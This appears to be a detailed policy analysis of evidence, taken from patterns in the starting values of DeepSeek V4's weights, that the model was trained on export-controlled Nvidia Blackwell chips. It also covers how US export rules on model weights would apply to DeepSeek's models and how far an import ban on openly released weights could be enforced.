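On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a method that closes part of the gap. His report finds number patterns in the weights of V4-Flash and V4-Pro that match Blackwell chips. Antipov (2026) notes in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that earlier suspicions rested mostly on officials' statements and information about shipments. The ozone treaty's advisers had suggested a similar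 "fingerprint" for solvents, but only in theory.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek's technical report on the models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes their design in detail.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters active for each token | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 43 | 61 |
| Experts in each layer | 256, plus one shared | 384, plus one shared |
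| Experts used for each token | 6, plus the shared one | 6, plus the shared one |
| Pre-training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |

The rule of thumb for training compute gives

- V4-Flash: 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- V4-Pro: 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V4-Flash therefore took about three-quarters as much compute as V3, and V4-Pro about three times as much. These figures cover only pre-training. DeepSeek then trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and trained each final model to imitate more than ten of them. The compute used for this later training is hard to estimate.

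For V3, DeepSeek gave the type of chip, the number of chips and the GPU hours for each stage. The corresponding sections on V4 list batch sizes and learning rates but none of these three facts. DeepSeek says it tested its method of moving data between experts on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and it released a version written for Nvidia's CUDA platform. But the speedups it reports are for running a model, so they are little evidence of which chips it used for pre-training.

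V4's design offers a few weak clues about the chips. V3 sent each token to experts on at most four machines, because the links between machines were slow. DeepSeek dropped that limit for V4. Faster links would make this easier, and Nvidia's GB200 systems can join 72 chips through NVLink, compared with eight in each of V3's machines. But DeepSeek also rewrote the software that splits up the work, and V4 uses fewer experts per token, so these changes could also explain why it dropped the limit.

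V4 also stores its expert weights in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and Blackwell was the first Nvidia generation with circuits for FP4 arithmetic. During training, however, DeepSeek converted these weights back to 8 bits before computing with them, and Hopper chips can also do 8-bit arithmetic. Like the previous clue, the use of FP4 therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips.

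### How starting values can reveal a chip

Many developers initialize their models with PyTorch, a free software library that generates the pseudorandom starting values from a single number called the seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A large model has far too many weights to fill one at a time, so the chip divides the job among threads, which run in parallel. The seed gives each thread its own list of numbers, and the threads write them into the model in turn. Where each number goes therefore depends on how many threads there are.

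Suppose a seed gives thread A the list 3, 8, 1; thread B the list 5, 2, 9; thread C the list 7, 4; and thread D the list 6, 0. One chip has only threads A to C, and another has all four.

| Position in the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with three threads | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Chip with four threads | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

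The two chips produce the same numbers only in the first three positions. Suppose that training then changes every number a little and the developer publishes 3.1, 5.2, 6.8, 7.7, 2.4, 3.9, 1.2 and 8.6. All eight are close to the first row, but only three are close to the second. Someone who knows the seed can therefore tell that the numbers came from the first chip.

Owen (2026) explains how this works with real chips in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. Nvidia groups a chip's threads into cores, which it calls streaming multiprocessors. PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core when there are enough weights to fill.

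| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (the main server version), H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

One of the main tables of weights in a V4-Flash expert has 4,096 × 2,048 entries, or about 8.4 million. If a Hopper chip and a B200 each filled such a table from the same seed, only the first 270,336 entries, about 3%, would match.

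After training, an investigator has neither the seed nor a clean copy of the starting values. But a model's vocabulary usually includes spare entries for symbols that never come up in training, and the weights for those entries keep their starting values almost exactly. Training changes most of the other weights substantially, but they keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to the Unemployment Labs report.

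The search for a match then takes four steps:

1. Pick a seed and a thread count, and calculate the starting values they would produce.
2. Compare these values with the published weights, position by position.
3. Repeat this for other seeds and thread counts, and keep the combination that fits best.
4. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that played no part in the search.

The last step guards against chance matches. Anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that fits a particular set of numbers by luck, but it will not predict weights that the search has never seen.

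### How strong the match is

Even a faint relationship becomes clear when one measures it over enough weights. Roughly,

strength of the match ≈ correlation × √(number of weights compared).

The result is in sigma, which measures how far a result is above random variation. A correlation of only 0.05 across a million weights is 50 sigma.

Unemployment Labs searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, and expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma. That estimate seems right, perhaps slightly cautious, since a standard approximation for the largest of N random results, √(2 ln N), gives 7.7 for six trillion. Chance is not a serious explanation for the report's results, because the strongest match for each of the six Chinese models whose results indicated Blackwell chips ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reached 20.

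The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly said what hardware they used. For one of these, Nemotron-3 Ultra, Nvidia had said it used the GB200 in one phase of training, and the weights match a chip with 152 cores. The result still leaves some room for error. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

The results for other Chinese companies are also reassuring because they vary. Among the models DePue could read, the newest from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and two other developers matched Hopper. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 on a different kind of chip, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in that model.

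DePue also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The report includes no such test for V4-Pro.

A high sigma rules out coincidence, but it doesn't rule out another chip producing the same layout. DePue found that the MI300X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, can reproduce the Blackwell layouts. The MI300X normally uses a different number of cores, but an operator can configure it to use 148 or 152, as DePue did.

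To tell Nvidia's chips from AMD's, he used a calculation that gives very slightly different results on each. The results differed for 377 of the values he examined in V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none, which excludes AMD for V4-Flash. The other 14 matched neither.

The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro. Unemployment Labs considers AMD chips very unlikely for that model, because DeepSeek would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. It had no obvious reason to do that, except perhaps to mislead investigators, and it would hardly have chosen to imitate a chip it was not allowed to import.

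As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication. This is a weakness, since the work is less than a month old and comes from a single group. DePue also used to work for one of DeepSeek's competitors. But anyone can download V4's weights and repeat the search, including DeepSeek, which presumably still knows the seed. That makes the evidence much easier to check than the anonymous testimony about smuggling.

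### From initialization to training

The pattern shows which type of chip created V4's starting values, but not which chips did the training. Tom's Hardware blurred this difference when it reported strong evidence that developers had used Blackwell chips for training, and Owen points out that TechCrunch also went further than the original report. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* calls the patterns consistent "only" with Blackwell, but then describes the AMD alternative.

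DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Blackwell chips. Developers normally initialize a model on the machines that will train it, often with the same program, and moving V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion starting values would be awkward. Still, a company could start on one cluster and switch to another after a week, or use several types of chip together.

This matters for a made-with rule because initialization takes almost no computing power. Producing a pseudorandom number might take 100 operations, so initializing V4-Pro's weights would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Its pre-training took about 60 billion times as many. The chip use that the weights directly show would be far too small to count under a rule with a minimum share of 10%, or even 0.1%.

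A workable rule would therefore have the government presume, when a model's starting values match a controlled chip, that the developer trained the model on that type of chip unless the developer shows otherwise. DeepSeek would be well placed to rebut this presumption because it has the records of its training run. The presumption seems fairer than one based on a developer's silence about its hardware, since it rests on evidence about a particular model and would not affect the many small developers who never mentioned it.

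The method can also miss controlled chips. If a company initializes and trains a base model on lawfully bought Hopper chips, then does months of reinforcement learning on smuggled Blackwells, the weights will still match Hopper because reinforcement learning adds no new starting values. Likewise, R1 should carry V3's pattern whatever chips DeepSeek used for the extra training that made it a reasoning model, and the distilled versions should carry the patterns of the Alibaba or Meta models they started from.

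Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is an intermediate case. Most of its weights date from the company's Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, which are Blackwell chips. Moonshot seems to have added new weights to an old model and initialized them on the newer chips. An investigator who sampled only the old weights or only the new ones would have missed one of the two chip generations.

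### How many chips DeepSeek would have needed

Unemployment Labs estimates that training took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro. It divided each model's training compute by the speed of a chip and the length of training, assuming that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed and that training lasted six to eight weeks for V4-Flash and two to three months for V4-Pro.

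A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so V4-Pro needs

9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.35 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 3.4 million GPU hours.

A cluster of 2,250 chips would do that much computation in about 63 days, which agrees with the estimate. For V4-Flash, the same calculation gives about 880,000 GPU hours, or 650 to 870 chips running for six to eight weeks. That is below the best estimate but well within the full range of 250 to 4,500 chips. The range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips. Owen reports that Unemployment Labs itself has little confidence in these numbers.

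The estimates are still useful for judging scale. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. The estimates also suggest that the number of smuggled Blackwells in the allegation against DeepSeek, several thousand, is plausible. But they cannot prove the allegation, because they assume that DeepSeek did all the pre-training on the type of chip that initialized the model.

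### Why this does not settle the dispute over V3

V3's weights match a Hopper chip with 132 cores. This is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s, and it excludes the A100 and the H20, which have fewer cores. It does not exclude the H100 or the H200, which also have 132 cores and therefore leave the same pattern.

This makes no difference for V3 under the type reading, because all three chips were controlled in 2024. It could decide the case under the breach reading, because an H800 might have been bought lawfully in the summer of 2023, whereas an H100 acquired then would almost certainly have reached China illegally.

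The method is also likely to become less useful. Now that DePue has published it, developers that want to hide their chips can avoid leaving this trace in future models. In February 2026, according to Reuters, a US official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of its American chips. If DeepSeek tried, it missed this one. Outsiders also can't use the method on models whose weights are not released.

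A government could therefore rely on the method mainly for models that are already public. For later models, a Blackwell pattern would still be informative because few developers would fake one, but its absence would be much less informative.

### Where the chips were

There are no reports that the US government has licensed any Blackwell chips for export to China, so under the breach reading the case depends almost entirely on the location of V4's chips. For V3, it depended instead on when the H800s were sold.

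The weights don't show where the model was trained. A B200 trains a model the same way in Inner Mongolia as in Johor, the Malaysian region where many data centers are. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a fund manager who described chips sitting in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used both routes, acquiring servers with GB300 chips and also using GB300s in Thailand. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, in Tom's Hardware, said that buying the chips was illegal but renting them was "apparently fair game". Kimi K3's weights match the GB200 or GB300, which is consistent with either route or both.

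General evidence about China's chip supply does not narrow this down much. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Enough hardware was certainly available to rent. Owen cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, more than 100 times the best estimate for V4-Pro.

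Chips were also smuggled on a large scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on its own data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Part of its public evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of this gap does not reflect smuggling, because China counts goods by where they were made and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips. None of this evidence identifies DeepSeek as a buyer.

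### Applying the three readings

The table assumes that DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Blackwell chips and that the rule treats the model as Chinese because DeepSeek is headquartered in China.

| How DeepSeek got access | Type reading | Breach reading | Origin reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips in its own data center in China | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chips rented abroad from a data center that bought them lawfully | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
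| Chips rented abroad from a data center that obtained them by deceiving the seller | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Chips bought by a foreign subsidiary before the May 2026 guidance | Covered | Unclear | Covered |

The type and origin readings cover V4 in every row, so a government would not need to know where the chips were or who owned them. The uncertainty about AMD doesn't matter either, since the MI300X also needs a license for export to China and comes from an American company. The main gap in the evidence is whether DeepSeek went on to train V4 on the same chips. If it only started V4 on Blackwells and did nearly all the training on Huawei's chips, for example, the type reading would not cover the model if it required a minimum share of training on controlled chips.

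If the rule instead defined a model's origin by the data center's location, then under any reading it would not cover a V4 trained in a member country.

Renting makes the type reading harder to defend in one respect. The US rule on remote access took effect almost seven months after DeepSeek released V4. If DeepSeek rented its chips openly from a lawful owner, it did what the US government had told companies they could do. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Under the type reading, a model trained that way would also be banned or restricted, even though its chips had never left the country.

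DeepSeek would have less reason to complain about V4 than about V3, because US controls covered Blackwell chips from the start.

The result for V4 is most uncertain under the breach reading. In the third row of the table, somebody broke the law to obtain the chips, but DeepSeek may not have known, and the chips never physically reached it. If a rule counted network access as reaching the developer, an innocent customer would lose its model because the company renting out the chips had committed fraud. If the rule didn't count network access, smugglers could set up a rental company abroad and sell computing time that the rule didn't cover. The result in the fourth row depends on whether a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needed a license between May 2025 and May 2026, which lawyers could dispute for years.

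A government would also have to make its case separately for each model. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300 and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, so DeepSeek apparently used at least two types of machine. One set could have been in Inner Mongolia and the other in a rented data center. Proof that DeepSeek smuggled the B200s would then apply only to V4-Flash.

The weights make the smuggling allegations somewhat more credible. The Information's sources and the administration official both said, months before anyone could check, that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, and they seem to have been right. But a source who knew only that DeepSeek was renting Blackwells would also have named the right chip. Whether the controls were breached depends on where the chips were, and the case for a breach still relies on unnamed sources for that.

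## The US rule of January 2025 on model weights, applied to DeepSeek

A provision of the US AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, made a foreign model's legal status depend on the chips used to train it. It made little difference whether the developer had smuggled the chips, bought them lawfully or rented them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025. Most of it concerns chip exports. A shorter part created a new category on the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models.

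### What the weight control covered

Category 4E091 covered the weights of models whose training took 10²⁶ or more operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward that total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not. Training at the threshold costs about $140 million on H100s running at 40% of peak speed and costing $2 an hour each.

A company needed a license to send such weights to any country, or to pass them to another user within a foreign country. BIS would deny applications by default unless the recipient was based in one of 19 listed places, which included the United States, Japan, Taiwan and much of western Europe. A license exception let companies based in those places receive the weights without a license, and store them in most other countries if the data center met security requirements.

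BIS used computing power as a proxy for what a model can do. It reasoned that more compute generally produces a better model, and that developers set a compute budget before training. A developer would therefore usually know in advance whether its model would be controlled. BIS added that it would consider better measures if they became available.

The rule made two exceptions. The first covered published weights, meaning those that anyone can obtain and pass on. It also let a developer train published weights further, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations (more in some cases), and keep the result private without the control applying. The second covered private models that were no more capable than the best published one, because BIS thought nobody would steal such a model when one at least as capable was freely available.

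### Model weights as a "direct product"

In export law, a direct product is something a company makes directly with a particular technology, piece of software or production plant. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with listed US technology can be a direct product, which is partly how US controls apply to Nvidia's chips.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a foreign-made model came under US jurisdiction if it was "produced by a complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" outside the United States. The plant or component also had to be subject to US export regulations and on the list of advanced chips and computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips and servers would count as major components, so the rule treated a data center as a plant and model weights as its product.

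Direct product rules usually depend on the destination as well. The rule for national security items, for example, applies only if a foreign-made item meets both a product test and a country test, according to Bureau of Industry and Security regulations. The rule for model weights covered every destination in the world, so the country test was always met.

Suppose a British company trains a private model in Norway with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s. To give a copy to a Brazilian company, it needs an American license, which BIS will probably refuse. It can keep a copy in its own data center in Brazil if the security is good enough. If it had trained the model entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction, the American rule would not have applied.

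The type of chip didn't matter for a model made in the United States, because the weights were already under US jurisdiction. For a foreign model, the chips gave the United States a legal basis for control. BIS also wanted to reduce the risk that American technology would contribute to models that malicious users could obtain.

### How close this came to a made-with rule

The January 2025 rule is the closest a government has come to treating a model as made with controlled chips. Weights met the test in its direct product rule if they were produced with a listed chip and that chip was subject to US regulations. The test resembles the type reading, but the second condition adds some of the origin reading.

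That addition could have made the rule harder to apply to DeepSeek's H800s. A lawyer could argue that an H800 made in Taiwan and delivered to China in the summer of 2023, before BIS listed the type, was never subject to US regulations. BIS would presumably have disagreed. Blackwell chips would not have raised this problem, because US controls covered them from the start.

BIS stated that nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. The size of a training run was therefore evidence of the kind of chip used. A government that knew a model had passed the threshold would have a good part of its case without needing an informant or a fingerprint in the weights. This inference is weaker now than in January 2025 because some Chinese developers train large models on other chips, as Meituan says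 it did for LongCat-2.0. It also fails for smaller models, which a developer could train on a modest number of older chips.

BIS did not set a minimum share of training that had to take place on listed chips. It is unclear, for example, whether H100s would have been a "major component" of the plant if a developer had done 5% of its initial training on them and 95% on Huawei chips.

The 2025 rule differed from a made-with rule mainly in the direction of its restriction. A made-with rule would keep a model out of the countries that had joined an agreement. The 2025 rule restricted sending weights out, with a license exception that favored recipients in friendly countries. If DeepSeek had trained a large enough private model on listed chips, it would have needed a license to give the weights to a company in Brazil or to another company in China, but it could apparently have sent them to an American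 company under the exception. Keeping a Chinese model out of the American market would not have served the rule's purpose, which was to keep powerful models away from US adversaries.

BIS also wrote that the rule imposed no new restrictions on using models over the internet, through apps or programming interfaces. This was in line with its older view of hosted software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes that view: a company that let foreigners use software on an American server was not exporting it, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The rule would therefore not have affected DeepSeek's chatbot, whatever the size of its model, because the chatbot sends users only its answers.

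### Applying the rule to V3, R1 and V4

The rule formally took effect on January 13, 2025, 18 days after DeepSeek released V3 and a week before it released R1. Companies did not have to comply until May 15. When V4 came out in April 2026, the weight control was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it. The table assumes the rule was fully in force for all three models.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold | Weights published |
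|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3% | Yes |
| R1, including V3-Base | Up to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5% | Yes |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (pre-training only) | 2.5% | Yes |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (pre-training only) | 9.7% | Yes |

None of the models comes near the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed about four and a half years to reach it at the speed it trained V3. The estimates for V4 are less certain because they leave out the training that followed pre-training, but V4-Pro would have reached the threshold only if this later training had taken more than nine times as much compute as pre-training. The pre-training compute for V3, V4-Flash and V4-Pro combined comes to less than a sixth of the threshold.

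The rule would therefore not have covered these models even if DeepSeek had kept them all private. Publishing the weights would have exempted them even if each had taken 100 times as much compute.

Even if DeepSeek had published V3 but kept R1 private, R1 would have been outside the rule. The rule allowed up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of added training for a private modification of a published model, and R1's added training took less than 1% of that.

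DeepSeek's habit of releasing weights would have been especially valuable for a larger model. An unpublished model above the threshold was among the most tightly controlled items on the list, but its developer could end the control by releasing the weights to everyone, including the governments and criminals BIS wanted to keep them from. BIS accepted this exception because it knew of no open model above the threshold and thought the best private models were more capable than the open ones. The exception was therefore reasonable for the models of January 2025, but it would have given the developer of a very large model a legal reason to publish it.

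### Lowering the threshold

The most obvious fix is to lower the threshold. It would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the original figure, to cover all four models. A threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth of the original, would definitely miss V3 and R1, and might miss V4-Pro. By the rule of thumb, V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, but a more detailed count for V3 was about 12% higher than the rule-of-thumb estimate, and the same difference would put V4-Pro above 10²⁵.

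A threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ would cover far more than frontier models. At the H100 speed and price used above, training at that scale would cost less than $3 million, which many startups could afford. As long as published weights remained exempt, the lower threshold would affect only private models, and DeepSeek's could still circulate freely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered controls at this level but rejected them as ineffective, because models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. BIS acknowledged that some of these models had "shown concerning capabilities".

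Tang and Tran report that members of their working group raised a related objection to monitoring rented computing power. If a customer split one large job across about ten clusters, catching it might require monitoring thresholds ten times lower than the size of job the government wanted to control. Cloud companies would then have to record more about academic researchers, startups and other lawful users. Other members replied that a well-chosen threshold would still apply mainly to very large and expensive clusters.

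The comparison with model weights is imperfect, because a weight control does not require anyone to watch what customers do. But lowering the threshold creates the same kind of burden. Every company near the threshold has to count its operations and check where it sends its weights, although few of them have anything to do with the problem. Developers are also finding ways to train models with less compute, so a threshold low enough to cover V3 might soon be too high to cover an equally capable successor.

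### Including open weights

If BIS had removed the exemption for published weights but kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, DeepSeek's models would still have fallen below it. As of January 2025, BIS knew of no open model that the change would have covered.

A rule with this change and a threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ would cover V3, R1 and V4. It would also cover at least the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 if Alibaba trained it on listed chips. Meta would have needed a license to offer Llama for download worldwide, and BIS would have had to presume denial for most of the world.

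BIS gave several reasons for exempting open models. Small research groups use them to study safety and to develop defenses against cyberattacks. Companies without the money to train a large model build products on them, and BIS pointed out that small developers had made many of the best translation applications this way. Governments and independent researchers can also examine an open model's risks directly. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep monitoring open models.

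These are good reasons not to restrict open models in general. They are less persuasive against a narrow rule for models trained on smuggled chips, because researchers would still have many other open models to study. The 2025 rule could not make that distinction because its terms did not depend on how a developer had obtained its chips.

### Testing performance instead of compute

A third option is to control models that score above a certain level on a set of tests. This would fit DeepSeek's models better, because the company got strong results from comparatively little compute. R1 shows the problem with counting operations, since the training that made it a reasoning model adds little to the total in the table.

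The 2025 rule already contained a version of this test in its exception for private models. BIS wrote in its explanation that it would not control models less powerful than the best published one. But the note to category 4E091 compared training operations instead, exempting a model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks.

These descriptions can give opposite results. If V4-Pro were the best published model and an American company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a slightly worse private model, that model would be exempt under BIS's explanation because a better one is already published. Under the note, it would probably be controlled, since DeepSeek used only about a twentieth as many operations to pre-train V4-Pro. BIS planned to issue guidance on such cases with the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy,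 and that guidance might have resolved the conflict.

A performance test would have its own problems. It would cover small models that inherit their abilities through distillation, perhaps including some of R1's distilled versions. Developers could not be sure whether the test would cover a model until they had finished training it, and they could train it to do badly on the official tests. A fixed passing score would also cover more and more ordinary models as the field advanced. BIS could avoid that by measuring each model against the best published one, but this would always exempt the best published model, which at times might be DeepSeek's.

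The most serious problem for a made-with rule is that a model's performance is weak evidence of which chips it was trained on. A training run of 10²⁶ operations was at least some evidence of advanced hardware, but a model trained on Huawei chips could also score highly on a mathematics test. The government would have to prove separately that the developer used controlled chips, for example from the number patterns in V4's weights.

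The table compares the repairs, assuming that DeepSeek's chips met the rule's conditions.

| Change to the 2025 rule | Covers V3, R1 and V4? | Other models it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2 × 10²⁴; published weights exempt | No | Private models that cost a few million dollars to train |
| Threshold of 10²⁶; published weights included | No | Very large open models |
| Performance test; published weights exempt | No | Capable private models of any size |
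| Threshold of 2 × 10²⁴; published weights included | Yes | Many large open models, including Llama |
| Performance test; published weights included | Yes, if the passing score is low enough | Capable open models of any size, including distilled ones |

Only the last two rows would have covered DeepSeek's models, and both require a license for publishing weights. DeepSeek would have been very unlikely to apply for one. American and European developers of open models probably would have complied, so the burden would have fallen mostly on them rather than on DeepSeek, which prompted the change.

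### The repeal and what replaced it

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal Federal Register notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and US allies had protested against the rule as a whole. Its worldwide limits on chip exports affected many more of them than the weight control did.

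The formal repeal took another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during that time which parts of the rule were still valid. BIS removed category 4E091 on November 19, 2026, as part of its rule on remote access to chips. The direct product rule for weights depended on that category, so it no longer applies to anything. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for the chips themselves.

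The new rule does not replace the weight control, because it requires licenses for chips, not models. Other measures from 2026 also concern access to chips. Tang and Tran explain that the licenses for H200 sales to China require exporters to disclose prospective remote users and prohibit unauthorized access by third parties. Neither these conditions nor the House bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would restrict a model because of the chips used to train it.

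The AI Diffusion Rule had also tried to control training before it happened. Chip buyers using its license exception had to promise not to rent their chips to companies based outside the 19 listed places for training controlled models, unless BIS approved. BIS also warned cloud companies that helping such customers train a controlled model could make them responsible for an illegal export of the weights. A cloud company knows which chips a customer is renting and for how long, so it has much of the evidence that is hard to recover from a finished model.

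Some members of Tang and Tran's working group discussed reviving part of this approach for Blackwell-class systems, but to control access to chips rather than the export of weights. Exporters would ship the most advanced chips to foreign data centers only if the operators screened their users, stayed at approved locations and allowed audits. The group generally considered this "quite doable" abroad. If such conditions had applied to the data centers where DeepSeek may have rented Blackwell chips, auditors might now have records establishing whether it trained V4 there, but they would have no such records for any chips smuggled to Inner Mongolia.

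## Open release: what enforcement could still reach

If a government proved that DeepSeek trained V4 on controlled chips and banned imports of the model, it would still have to enforce the ban. DeepSeek put V4's weights on Hugging Face in April 2026, so copies had been circulating for more than six months when Unemployment Labs published its evidence in November.

### How far the weights spread

| Model | Released | Downloads from Hugging Face | Date of count |
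|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 16.5 million | May 23, 2026 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million | May 23, 2026 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 24.7 million | May 23, 2026 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 16 million | May 23, 2026 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2.97 million | Mid-May 2026 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 1.72 million | Mid-May 2026 |

The V4 figures come from DeepSeek's collection page on Hugging Face, and the others from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 open models.

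Lambert and Brand count any request to the servers that hold a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software tests, so these numbers don't measure how many working copies exist. If all 2.97 million downloads of V4-Pro had been complete, Hugging Face would have sent out about 2.6 billion gigabytes in three weeks, or more than a terabyte every second. Many of the requests were probably partial or automated. But the figures can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and run it on a thousand servers.

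Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used a stricter count, with at most one download per user per day. R1 was still the most downloaded of the models created in the year to August 2025, with 2.8% of the total.

Use through hosting companies also grew. OpenRouter passes customers' queries to models hosted by many companies. In Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data on open models, V3 and R1 together handled as much as 75.6% of the text in June 2025. DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1% by January 2026, as the shares of Xiaomi and others rose. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks.

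DeepSeek's models have fewer derivatives (versions that other people have fine-tuned or otherwise altered) than Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, probably because V3 and R1 are too large for most hobbyists to retrain. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives about 6,000 for DeepSeek, 27,000 for Llama and 113,000 for Qwen. A ban on DeepSeek's models would therefore be somewhat easier to enforce than a ban on Qwen, since there are fewer altered versions to find.

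A ban on DeepSeek alone would also disrupt less research than a ban on all Chinese models. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that used a single family of models. Qwen accounted for 49.9%, which leaves about 11% for DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that no central source fully records where open models have gone, so no government could compile a complete list of copies.

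### From the repository to a private server

American companies began offering DeepSeek's models within days of their release. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud service on January 29, 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released it, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). Amazon followed on January 30. By the time Amazon introduced a fully managed version, thousands of its customers had deployed R1 models, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*.

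V4 spread even faster. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* gives the same release date for Nvidia's hosted version as for the weights on Hugging Face. Microsoft was offering both sizes of V4 by April 30, six days after the release (Savage, 2026, *Introducing DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro in Microsoft Foundry*). DeepSeek published the final V4-Pro in August, and Nvidia hosted it 11 days later.

The US government was an early user too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, ran V4-Pro on rented H200 and B200 chips. It needed only the weights and a cloud account, not DeepSeek's cooperation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on May 1, put the model about eight months behind the best American ones.

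A private company can do the same on its own hardware. Suppose an American insurance company wants to use V4-Pro to summarize claims. The 865-gigabyte download takes about two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face gives two commands, one to install the software and another to start the model. After that, the insurer can disconnect the server from the internet and V4-Pro will keep working.

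A ban could act at several points along this path. The numbers of actors in the table are rough estimates.

| Point of enforcement | Who is involved | How a government could check | Cost of policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Hugging Face, Alibaba's ModelScope and a few others | Search for the model and its derivatives | Low for labeled copies, higher for disguised ones |
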